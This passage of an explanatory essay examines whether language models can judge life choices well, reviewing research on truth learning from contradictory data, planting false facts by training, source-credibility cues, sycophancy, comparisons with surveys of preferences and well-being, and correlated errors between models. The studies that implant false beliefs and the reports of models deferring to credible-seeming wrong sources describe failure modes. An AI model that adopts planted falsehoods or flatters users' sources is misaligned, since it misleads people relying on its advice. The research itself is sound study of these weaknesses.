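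In *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, Dodds and Frank (2014) had people rate 100,000 words from 24 corpora in 10 languages. They found more positive than negative words in all of them, largely regardless of how common the words were. Mostly pleasant words in a thousand posts about moving abroad would therefore be normal, and a researcher would have to compare them with posts about staying at home to tell whether they were unusually positive. The raters judged words one at a time, so the study doesn't show whether people also describe their big decisions too favourably.

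### When training documents disagree

Such text contains many contradictory claims, and a model trained on it may learn the more common claim or the better supported one. An early test, *TruthfulQA* (2021), consists of questions on which many people hold false beliefs. The large models of that time answered much less truthfully than humans, and the paper considered larger models unlikely to solve the problem. Those scores are now out of date. The test also could not show how much of the error came from how often a false belief appeared in the training text, because the experimenters did not control that text.

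Krestnikov had that control. For *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), he trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random. In the other, a single false rule produced the wrong solutions to every problem of the same type. He then measured how much probability a model gave to the correct solution compared with all the wrong solutions that his error generator could have produced:

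share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total P of the wrong solutions).

A model that only reproduced the proportions in its text would score 50%. A model with 86 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) scored 59% against random errors. It scored 49% against the consistent false rule, so it had no preference for the truth. Models with up to 3 billion parameters scored about 55 to 57% against random errors and 50% against the consistent false rule. The exception was a false rule that changed only one step of each solution. The score there was about 56%, and Krestnikov cannot explain why.

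For questions about life, the difference between random errors and errors that agree matters more than the modest size of the advantage for correct solutions. When errors are random, each wrong answer is different, and none of them gets much probability. Krestnikov also trained models on text with four different random errors for every correct solution. The correct solution got 36% of the probability, although it made up only 20% of the text. A model that picks its most likely answer can therefore be right even when most of its training text is wrong. If all the errors agree, this advantage disappears and the model favors the more common solution. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model gave the false solution more probability in 72% of problems. When 80% followed it, the model did so in 90% of problems.

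Popular mistakes about well-being resemble the false rule more than the random errors. The women in Texas who guessed at the moods of richer and poorer people mostly erred in the same direction, by exaggerating the difference. If people who write about money do the same, a model trained on their text won't have the scattered wrong answers that helped in Krestnikov's first condition. His models were small, and he trained them almost entirely on short mathematics problems, from arithmetic to differentiation. He also ran a test on altered Wikipedia paragraphs, in which the models again failed to filter out a consistent substitution. He makes no claim about commercial systems.

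Frequency has weaker effects on a model that has already learned the truth. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), an existing 8-billion-parameter model received further training on 40 false facts. It accepted 8% of them after one document per fact, 28% after 100 and 32% after 500. *On Fact and Frequency* (2025) similarly found that the more common a model estimated a statement to be, the less likely it was to call it false.

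### What a model states and what it does with it

A model may not apply a claim in its advice even after learning it thoroughly. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on text that repeated a false capital for each of several countries a thousand times, such as Berlin for France. In direct comparisons between the true and false capitals, the models favoured the false one in 95.8 to 100% of cases. Each model then answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was in a given group of four cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to choose one of eight cities. This procedure chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did after matching training on truthful text. Overall accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, so much of the loss came from errors that seemed unrelated to the false claim.

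If advice about life works the same way, asking a chatbot whether friendship matters more than money is a poor test of what it will tell the woman. It might agree with the proverb and then recommend the job, or do the reverse.

In the same study, some models learned from Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20 that reported more than 180 arrests for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action of some kind against 183 people and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Models trained on the posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. They often repeated the story even when they did not reproduce the number. This is worrying for choices like the woman's, which depend on the size of the effects.

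### Learning which sources to favour

A model that learned which writers tend to be right would do better than one that only counted how many held each view. There is some evidence that pretraining encourages this. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examined news articles in which annotators had labelled each event as real or not. About 2.1% of the events counted as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about 0.09% of the time, roughly twice the 0.044% expected if false events were scattered at random. A model can therefore predict text a little better by keeping track of whether a document has been accurate so far. The labels reflect how an article presents an event, which is not quite the same as whether the event happened. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that models group writers with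 common features and learn which groups tend to make true statements.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed experimentally that a source's past accuracy can change what a model learns from it later. They replaced the names of famous people with made-up aliases and added statements of which alias stood for whom. Each statement carried one of two meaningless tags. Statements with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training data, and statements with the other never did. In a second round of training, the model saw statements about new aliases, and only the tags indicated which statements were reliable. Afterwards it answered questions about the new aliases better when their statements carried the reliable tag. The effect was small but held up over 20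 repetitions, and it was stronger in larger models.

A text's style can affect how much weight a model gives its claims in training. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting biographies in different styles, with five texts for each version. After training on both, a model with 7 billion parameters gave more probability to the newspaper-style version than to the novel-style one for 64% of the details. It favored correctly spelled text over badly spelled text for about 60%. A model that had learned to favor such features might give a research report more weight than a forum slogan.

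Li and colleagues then tested where the preference came from. They added more biographies in a neutral style, some agreeing with one version and some with the other. When the neutral texts were evenly split, the preference for newspapers disappeared, and when nine in ten agreed with the novels, the model came to favour novels. The same method made models favour one group of invented newspapers over another. The models had learned to favour sources that agree with most other text. This is nearly as good as favouring accurate sources when most text is right. But if careful research contradicts what most people write about money and happiness, the same habit could lead a model to discount the research.

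Progress during training isn't steady either. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested saved copies of an open model, OLMo 3, from different points in its pretraining. The researchers showed each copy obvious truths and falsehoods, then asked about claims that sound false but are true, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Performance rose and collapsed repeatedly as the model alternated between judging what was true and judging what sounded true. On a related arithmetic test, accuracy dropped from 81% to zero and returned to 82% within 40 billion tokens of further training. Larger models were steadier but still alternated on harder tasks. The same problem could affect a model's judgments about how to live, since advice on that subject is full of claims that sound true.

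### Evidence that a model reads while answering

Chatbots increasingly search the web before they reply, so their answers depend only partly on what they learned in training. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) gave models 238 contested questions along with 2,208 paragraphs from web pages arguing for opposite answers. The models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored signs of quality that people notice, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. This is compatible with the preference for formal writing that Li and colleagues found, because Li and colleagues tested models that had learned the texts in training instead of reading them alongside a question.

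Repeating a claim can make models much more likely to accept it. Metales and colleagues gave models false claims about invented people, together with either one news report or three identical reports from different outlets. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three. Phi4, which is somewhat larger, accepted 21% and 90%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more capable model, rose only from 64% to 76%, a difference that could be due to chance. When a note said that all the copies came from one wire story, Gemini accepted none of the claims, while the two smaller models ignored the note. But Gemini accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently, although nothing showed that they were independent.

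Models also differ in how much a source's reputation sways them. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attached a wrong answer to a source and described the source as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The cue led Google's Gemma to the wrong answer in 1.3% of cases when the source was described as right 20% of the time, and in 58.6% when it was described as right 90% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 7.4% and 9.6%. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), a false claim swayed models far more often when it came from a source that seemed credible than when the user stated it as their own belief. The woman may therefore get a different reply if she writes "studies show that people regret this" than if she writes "I think I'd regret this".

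Telling models to consider the credibility of their sources helps somewhat. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), this instruction weakened the effect of repetition, but only the largest of the Llama models then ranked its sources consistently. None of the models in *The SMeL Test* (2025) reliably followed the trustworthy source when two sources contradicted each other, and some tended to favour whichever came first or last.

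What a model learned in training can also outweigh what the user has just told it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gives a formal account of how a pairing that was very common in the training text can override a rarer one that the details in the prompt support. A model may therefore give the usual advice about job offers even if the woman mentions that her friends are also her carers.

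### Why results about facts may not carry over to ways of life

By late 2026 there was good evidence that models are influenced both by how often a claim appears and by signs that it is reliable, and that they learn the truth somewhat more easily when the false claims differ from one another. None of the training experiments used a model as large as the ones companies deploy, so the balance of these effects may favor the truth more in commercial systems. It is harder to know whether the results apply at all to advice about life.

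In nearly all these experiments, something outside the disputed documents settled which claim was right. Krestnikov's problems had provable answers, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues supplied questions and answers that showed which tag was unreliable. Outside the laboratory, most text gives the right capital of France because mistakes about capitals conflict with timetables, maps and what residents know. When someone corrects such a mistake, the correction reaches the training text, and the source of the mistake looks less reliable to a model that learns from agreement.

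Mistakes about what makes a life good seldom face a clear test. If a career coach writes that ambitious people should always take the better offer, a reader who follows the advice and ends up lonely may blame the city, her new manager or herself. The coach loses nothing, and other writers repeat the rule. A model that learns to favour the sources most other text agrees with will then learn the consensus, including any shared bias.

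Claims about life satisfaction lie somewhere in between. The German survey did find that people's forecasts were wrong, and the results are in published papers that may be in a model's training text. But there are only a few such papers, and a great many posts by people who have never seen them. Training may give the papers extra weight because of their formal style, but the experiments don't show whether that would be enough to outweigh the posts.

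When a source claims that one life is more worthwhile than another, a model could at best extend to that claim the trust the source had earned on facts. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) examines a similar step. It gives fictional informants identical records of past accuracy and has them explain the same event by either a natural or a spiritual cause. Neither explanation is true or false within the task, so if a model gives the record less weight for the spiritual explanation, the difference measures how far it extends its trust and isn't scored as a mistake. Similarly, if a reliable economist told a model that friendship is worth more than achievement, experimenters could measure whether the economist's record swayed the model, but they would have no correct answer for judging whether it should.

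## Model judgments compared with surveys of people

Surveys can supply correct answers for two of the three claims a verdict may contain, those about preferences and satisfaction. Researchers have compared language models with both kinds of survey, and the models have matched people's choices better than they have predicted satisfaction. Part of the difference comes from what the researchers compared them with.

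### Choosing between two whole lives

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, and a broad sample of Americans to read pairs of life stories and choose which life they would prefer for themselves. Each story was three to five paragraphs long, described a person's work, income, family, friends and hobbies, and ended with their death.

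The paper prints one pair of lives as an example. Mia plays folk music with her brothers, earns $83,000 a year, never marries and dies at 73. Ryan is a pastor with a household income of $124,000 who enjoys mountain biking with his wife, goes through a failed adoption and dies at 79. GPT-5.4 chose Ryan's life in all four separate runs, mostly citing his income, marriage and meaningful work.

The researchers started from 28 stories and randomly varied the income, age at death and year of birth in each. Some versions also had a sentence about hardship at work or good health. In spring 2025, people recruited online chose one story from each of six pairs. About 70% of them returned about four weeks later for six more pairs, including one they had already seen. The main analysis covers 2,907 people and 29,748 choices, weighted to resemble the adult population. The researchers prompted GPT-5.4 to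 answer as an adult American, either with a single letter or after reasoning first. The survey results were still unpublished, so the model could not have learned them in training.

When two people saw the same pair of stories, they chose the same one 61% of the time. Their choices had a correlation of 0.22, which is the share of cases in which they agreed minus the share in which they disagreed, because each story was about equally likely to be chosen. A person and GPT-5.4 agreed about 66% of the time when the model answered directly (a correlation of 0.33) and about 68% when it reasoned first (0.36). GPT-5.4's choices therefore predicted a person's choice better than another person's choices did.

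### How much of the match is knowledge of people

A model could predict people better than another person does simply because it answers more carefully, or because it has no unusual tastes of its own. Abdel Haq and colleagues use a small mathematical model to distinguish between these explanations.

They first estimate how much of each answer is noise, assuming that people answer at random with probability *v* and otherwise follow their true preference. Two answers by the same person to the same pair can be related only if both follow the preference, so their correlation is (1 − *v*)². For the people in the survey, the correlation was 0.489, which gives *v* = 0.30. GPT-5.4 was much less noisy, with *v* = 0.09 when it answered directly and 0.06 when it reasoned.

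If everyone had the same true preferences, the answers of two different people would also have a correlation of 0.489. The actual correlation was 0.217, so people must want different things. Abdel Haq and colleagues assume a particular shape for how opinion varies from one pair of lives to the next, and estimate that on average about 80% of people truly prefer one life and 20% the other.

Finally, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate what correlation with people GPT-5.4 would have reached if it had always known which life the majority truly preferred. Because of noise and differences in taste, this ceiling is 0.38 for direct replies and 0.39 with reasoning. The actual correlations were 86% and 92% of these ceilings, and they take these percentages as the probability that the model correctly infers the majority preference. The standard errors are about 12 percentage points, so the true figures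 could be 100% or as low as about two thirds.

For a single user, the relevant figure is how often GPT-5.4 would match her own preference. In this mathematical model, GPT-5.4 guesses when it fails to infer the majority preference, and a guess is right half the time. Its chance of matching her is therefore 0.862 × 0.796 + 0.138 × 0.5, or about 76%, for direct replies and 77% with reasoning. GPT-5.4's own noise lowers these figures to 73% and 75%. An answer that always followed the majority preference would match her 80% of the time. Another person who answered without noise would match her about 72% of the time, so most of GPT-5.4's advantage over a stranger comes from answering more consistently.

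These are averages over very different kinds of pairs. Following the majority is nearly always right for the user when 95% of people want the same life, but it is right little more than half the time when people split 55 to 45. A choice between close friends and a much larger salary seems likely to divide people.

Telling the model about the user did not solve this. Abdel Haq and colleagues reran the test with each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children in the prompt, then added eight ratings, such as how willing the person was to work extra for more pay. The details changed many of the model's choices but hardly brought them closer to the respondent's. With all the details, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.36 for direct replies and fell from 0.36 to 0.33 with reasoning. Eight ratings are less than a user might reveal in a long conversation, but they included attitudes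 that bear directly on the trade-offs in the stories.

### Exchange rates between income and other goods

Because the stories vary randomly, researchers can also estimate how much income would make up for a shorter life or a harder job. Abdel Haq and colleagues divided the effect of each feature on choices by the effect of income, separately for people and for the model. The last two rows of the table show how far the model's valuations were from people's.

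| | People | GPT-5.4, direct | GPT-5.4, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with another person's choice | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Correlation with own choice on a repeated pair | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Effect of showing a story first (people = 1) | 1 | −5.15 | 1.68 |
| Value of a longer life | – | 44% higher | 126% higher |
| Weight of hardship at work | – | 32% lower | 75% higher |

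When the model replied directly, both of its valuations were within 50% of people's, and the differences could be due to chance. Reasoning made it better at predicting choices but worse at valuing what the stories contained, and it overvalued longevity by more than chance could explain. The researchers suggest that reasoning draws attention to a story's most striking features, while trading income against years of life may depend more on intuition.

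They also estimated how much people and the model valued each story as a whole, apart from the features they had varied, and the two sets of values were close. Across the 28 stories, people's values accounted for 84% of the variation in GPT-5.4's values when it answered directly and 58% when it reasoned first. This is a harder test than agreement about single choices, because the stories differ in family life, career and community in ways that nobody had assigned a value to.

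Other OpenAI models had different exchange rates. GPT-4o valued a longer life only 5% less than people did, but GPT-4.1 valued it 31% less and the smaller GPT-4o mini 72% less. Errors of this size matter in close decisions, as in the earlier example of people who exaggerated the effect of money more than the effect of friendship.

The order effect is also a problem for users. Which story came first influenced people slightly, but it influenced GPT-5.4's direct replies about five times as much, in the opposite direction. The researchers could correct for this statistically because they had randomised the order, but the woman with the job offer will describe one option first and can't make that correction.

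Abdel Haq and colleagues warn that models may be reproducing "systematic biases that masquerade as preferences". Their survey can't rule this out, because it treats people's choices as the correct answers. Comparing descriptions of two lives, each with its income stated, also resembles the conditions in which people overrate money. If people chose the richer life partly because of a focusing illusion, a model with the same bias would score well. The researchers propose testing models on problems where the best decision is known but people often miss it.

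### Predicting how satisfied people are

*Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) compared models' predictions of life satisfaction with people's own reports. The researchers took 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey, a large international survey. They wrote a profile of each person with details such as age, education, income, health, religion, and how much freedom the person felt they had. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Google's Gemma 3 27B then predicted each person's life satisfaction from the profile.

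Llama's and GPT's predictions were off by 1.57 points on average, and Gemma's by 1.80. Two simple regressions, which predict satisfaction from a weighted sum of the same characteristics, were off by 1.37. The gap between Gemma and the regressions, 0.43 points, is about as large as the effect of unemployment or marriage on life satisfaction.

The comparison favours the regressions in one respect. The researchers fitted them to the reported satisfaction of 80% of the sample and tested them on the rest, while the language models were given none of the answers. The prompts also asked for a number from 0 to 10, although the survey's scale runs from 1 to 10, which may have slightly increased the models' errors. But those errors followed a pattern that the difference in scale cannot explain.

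All four models were right about whether most factors raise or lower life satisfaction, but wrong about the size of many effects. They predicted that life satisfaction rises steeply with education, whereas in the survey education made little difference once income, health and similar factors were taken into account. (An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), names Claude as an exception on education.) The models also exaggerated the importance of democracy and the harm done by unemployment and poor health, and gave too little weight to income and to people's sense of freedom and control over their lives. Their errors were largest for people who rated their lives at 4 or below, who may need good advice most.

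Differences between countries nearly disappeared in the models' predictions. After adjustment for personal characteristics, average satisfaction in the survey ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it, while the models' figures mostly stayed within half a point of that level. The models did not predict the high satisfaction reported in Mexico, Colombia and Peru, and they predicted only modestly lower satisfaction in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe than in the United States. Satisfaction rises more steeply with income in poorer countries than in rich ones, but the models predicted almost the same relationship in both. Errors were also larger in countries with less internet access, as one would expect if a model learns mainly from places that produce a lot of text.

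To see how such errors might arise, Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave the models fabricated research papers about invented circumstances. In these papers, one circumstance, such as listening to unicorn voices, raised life satisfaction, and another, such as having a dinosaur companion, lowered it. The researchers then asked about five more circumstances whose wording moved step by step from the first to the second. The predictions of GPT, Gemma and, less regularly, Llama changed gradually along the series, though the papers had mentioned only its two ends. When the researchers swapped the two effects, the predictions changed in the opposite direction. Irrelevant fabricated papers had no such effect. Claude's predictions moved only slightly in the expected direction.

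Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that models rely on similarity of language rather than an understanding of well-being. The experiment shows that models extend a claim to whatever sounds similar. It is weaker evidence that they lack understanding, because a person who knew only the two invented facts might well guess the same way. Still, this tendency could plausibly explain why models overrate education, which people often write about as success. A promotion also sounds like success, so a model might overrate that too.

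The researchers tried to correct one error by telling Claude in its prompt that average life satisfaction in sub-Saharan Africa is usually lower than in most other regions. Its predictions for the four African countries they tested moved toward the survey's figures but did not reach them. Its predictions for Latin America, which the added text did not mention, also changed.

### Newer models

The four models were fairly small or old by late 2026. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026), Powdthavee, one of the researchers behind the earlier study, ran a similar test on six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models predicted the satisfaction of 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories, this time on the survey's own scale.

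In the survey, satisfaction rose by 0.217 points for each step up a ten-step ladder of household income. The models' predictions rose by between 0.239 and 0.284 points, slightly overstating the link. These slopes are unadjusted, whereas the 2025 figures were adjusted for education, health and other characteristics, so comparing them does not show that the newer models have overcorrected the earlier error.

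All six models' predictions still varied too little from person to person. Among people at the same income level, the typical spread of satisfaction was 2.17 points in the survey but 0.86 to 1.64 in the predictions, which is 24% to 60% smaller. Some of this narrowing is unavoidable, because a profile leaves out much of what makes lives differ, such as a recent bereavement or a happy friendship. Powdthavee found that regressions narrowed the spread too. As in the survey, the predictions varied most among people with low incomes, the unemployed and those who felt little control over their lives. The models also roughly identified where very low satisfaction was concentrated, but often misjudged how common it was.

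Powdthavee studied spread, so his results do not show whether newer models can predict an individual's satisfaction as well as a regression can. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they can, though it concerns survey answers more generally. On the American General Social Survey, the best model only matched a simple prediction from demographic traits, at about 59% correct. On the World Values Survey, every model was 13.9 to 21.8 percentage points less accurate than the demographic prediction when the models had to give a single answer.

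### Matching preferences and predicting satisfaction

GPT-5.4's success with life stories is compatible with the older models' poor predictions of satisfaction, because people often misjudge how satisfied a life would make them. A model that judged lives as people do would match their choices but could still mispredict the satisfaction ratings of people who lead those lives.

Better agreement with people's preferences can make a model as good a judge of satisfaction as the majority, but no better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the majority prefers the more satisfying life in 60% of choices. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4, when replying directly, sides with the majority about 93% of the time before its own noise is added, including lucky guesses. If its departures from the majority are unrelated to satisfaction, it picks the more satisfying life in 0.93 × 0.6 + 0.07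 × 0.4, or about 59%, of choices, compared with 60% for a model that matched the majority perfectly. If the majority were right in only 40% of choices, perfect agreement would lower the model's accuracy to 40%.

The two studies also used different standards. Abdel Haq and colleagues compared the model with one other person, a poor predictor. Pataranutaporn and colleagues compared their models with regressions fitted to tens of thousands of answers, which are hard to beat, and did not ask people to guess strangers' satisfaction from the same profiles. People might have done worse than the models. The models were also of different generations, and the life stories tested only American preferences, which English-language text probably covers best.

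Even on a desire-based account of well-being, matching the surveyed preferences may not be enough. The survey recorded what other people chose after reading two stories for a median of 2.2 minutes, which is weak evidence of the woman's own informed preferences. People may also knowingly choose a less satisfying life because they value something else in it, in which case the gap between preference and satisfaction is not a mistake.

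### Describing lives and predicting the effect of a change

The woman wants to know how moving would change her satisfaction. A model could describe the satisfaction of movers and stayers quite accurately and still get this wrong. Suppose that, for people like her, satisfaction would average 7.2 after staying and 7.0 after moving, and that a model predicts 7.0 and 7.4. Each prediction is within 0.4 points of the true average, a much smaller error than is typical for an individual in the World Values Survey. But the model predicts that moving would raise satisfaction by 0.4 points, when it would actually lower it by 0.2.

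Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether this happens in practice. They used an experiment on climate attitudes in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 psychological interventions or none. Three small, older models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) predicted each person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and environmental action.

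On a 100-point scale, the models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24.3 to 26.1 points, about the same as those of two regressions (23.0 and 23.7). For the average effect of an intervention, the models were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice the regressions' error of 4.3 to 4.4. Across countries, accuracy about answers was almost unrelated to accuracy about effects (correlation 0.10).

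When Li and Ji added examples of answers from similar respondents to the prompt, the models predicted individual answers better, but their estimates of effects became worse in eight of nine comparisons. For Claude, the error in the estimated effect on action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt, which asked the models to reason through a psychological theory of how values lead to behaviour, improved the estimates of effects in eight of nine comparisons but did not consistently improve predictions of individual answers.

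Part of the problem seems to be that models overestimate how closely people's actions match their beliefs. The correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was 0.11 among the participants but 0.39 in GPT's simulated answers. A model with the same tendency might predict that someone who says friends matter most will visit them every month after moving away.

Climate messages are very different from job moves, and larger models may do better, but the result still limits what satisfaction surveys can show. In one test, Powdthavee changed only the income in each profile, and Claude's predicted satisfaction rose by 0.154 points for each step up in income. Like the American income surveys, the World Values Survey can't show whether a raise would increase satisfaction by that much.

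### Where people disagree

Ideally, an adviser would tell the user when people disagree about a question. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) examined how well models reproduce disagreement about moral questions in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, for example for refusing to pay for a brother's degree. They rewrote the posts to hide their origin and gave each one to ten models as many times as there were human judgments on it.

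The researchers compared the share of people who found the behaviour in each dilemma acceptable with the share of a model's answers that did. The best single models differed from people by 25 percentage points on average, and a panel of several models by 22 points. The models matched people well where nearly everyone gave the same judgment. On the most evenly divided dilemmas, the gap grew to about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the panel, because the models often gave one answer nearly every time. A user who saw only those answers could not tell that people disagree about her question, which would be a sign that it is hard.

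The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Nine of the ten values were the same in both lists, so the models drew on values that people hold but repeated them far more often. If this carries over to life choices, a woman deciding whether to move away from her friends might hear a lot about her right to choose for herself and less about what she owes other people. But forum users are not a representative sample, and judging whether someone behaved badly is different from judging which life is better.

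Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, tested several ways of questioning models, using 144 moral scenarios that 727 Americans had rated and a survey of attitudes to family and gender roles in 32 countries. Asking a model directly what proportion of people would give each answer, or how widely their answers would vary, reproduced the range of opinion better than asking it the same question many times. The models were fairly good at predicting how much people would disagree but poor at estimating their own errors. The woman could therefore learn more by asking how and why people in her position disagree than by asking what she should do, though the reply would still be about what people prefer or approve of.

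### Consistency that appears only in the average

Researchers often ask a model many related questions and report its average answers, which can look more orderly than any of the individual answers. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini and DeepSeek, which of two wrongs was worse. The wrongs violated different principles, such as care, fairness, loyalty or respect for authority. They wanted to know whether the answers fitted any ranking. To fit one, a model that judges cruelty worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than disrespect, should also judge cruelty worse than disrespect.

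Each model received 12 sets of such questions, covering six levels of severity with the options in both orders. Of the 60 resulting sets of answers, 36 fitted a single ranking when the model had to favour the higher-ranked wrong at least half the time, but only eight did when it had to do so at least 90% of the time. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the way the answers failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. GPT-5.2, the most consistent model, gave the same result in both orders in only three of six cases.

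When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking. Those rankings were nearly identical, with physical harm the worst and disloyalty the least bad, much as most people rank them. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A model compares friendship, money and achievement as goods in a life. The table gives the probability that it favours the first good in each comparison, under two wordings of the question.

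| Comparison | First wording | Second wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship over money | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Money over achievement | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Friendship over achievement | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

Under the first wording, the model's preferences are circular: it favours friendship over money, money over achievement, and achievement over friendship. The second wording reverses all three preferences, so they are still circular. Yet the averages rank friendship first, money second and achievement third. In List's example, by contrast, consistent individuals formed an inconsistent majority.

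Wasson and colleagues read the models' choices from the first piece of text they produced, with reasoning switched off. Models that reason first may be more consistent. But Abdel Haq and colleagues' exchange rates are averages over thousands of choices, with the order of the stories randomised. GPT-5.4 may therefore value a longer life on average much as Americans do, and still weigh income against friendship differently when the woman mentions the salary first.

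## Experiments on agreement between models

A chatbot's reply can change with the wording of a question, so a careful user may ask again or try several chatbots. Suppose the woman with the job offer asks ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and all three advise her to stay. The same advice from three friends who had each moved for a job would be better evidence than advice from one of them. Whether three models are better evidence than one depends on how often they make the same mistakes.

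### Asking one model again

The simplest panel is a single model that answers the same question many times. If the settings also stay the same, the replies are independent draws from fixed probabilities, as Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. If a model answers "stay" with probability 0.7, "stay" will win a majority of 25 replies about 98% of the time. The woman would then know almost for certain which answer the model favours.

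Asking a model the same question repeatedly and taking the majority answer, which engineers call self-consistency, recovers the gain from voting that is lost by using a single random reply. Where the model is more often wrong than right, however, taking the majority makes the answer less reliable, as it does with a human jury. Sasahara and colleagues note that the split in the replies doesn't show when this is happening.

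She would learn more by varying the question between attempts. GPT-5.4's direct choices between life stories depended heavily on which story came first. Asking 25 times with the salary first would repeat any such effect each time, while alternating the order would reveal it.

### Nine models and about two votes

Repeated replies from one model are not independent, but replies from different companies' models might be. Kohli tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

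The nine models were each right on 64% to 72% of the pairs. Kohli calculated the correlation between the errors of every two models. The average was 0.391, so the formula for the effective number of voices gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the figure above 2.6.

Kohli also simulated how often the majority would have been right if the models had made their usual errors independently, allowing for some items being harder than others. The table compares the simulated and actual results on four tasks.

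| Task | Effective number | Majority right | Best single model | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main test | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second source | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing between two hypotheses | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two chatbot replies | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the last three tasks, the best single model beat the majority vote of nine models, but a user couldn't identify that model without knowing the correct answers. Weighting the models by their accuracy hardly helped.

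Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce the correlation. Claude and Gemini had the most similar errors, with a correlation of 0.60. Rewording the prompt barely changed the effective number of independent voices, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Groups of ten human labellers counted as four to six independent voices, but the comparison favours the people because their majority defined the correct answer.

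Answers were still more likely to be right when the models agreed. In the main test, all nine gave the same answer to 319 pairs. Accuracy was 90.9% on those pairs and 63.1% on the rest. Much of that difference may arise because models agree on easy questions. But the nine were wrong on 29 of the unanimous pairs (9.1%), while Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

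### Making the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in far more models. They compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the first leaderboard, this happened 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, it happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random.

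Models from the same company were more alike, and so were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A second model's opinion may therefore become less independent as models improve.

In a third test, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, a task closer to judging a person's options than answering exam questions. Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had chosen at random and independently, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some applicants may have deserved no interview, but when one model misjudges a person, the others would often misjudge them too. The woman would have the same problem if the usual advice about job offers doesn't suit her.

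Models can share errors without sharing a bias. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so good judges may choose them independently. The answer key can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that 37 models all got wrong. All 37 chose the same answer on one question, and 36 chose the same answer on each of six others. Some of this agreement arose because the test was flawed. People could find those flaws by checking the questions, but there is no answer key for the woman's choice.

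### Similar answers to open questions

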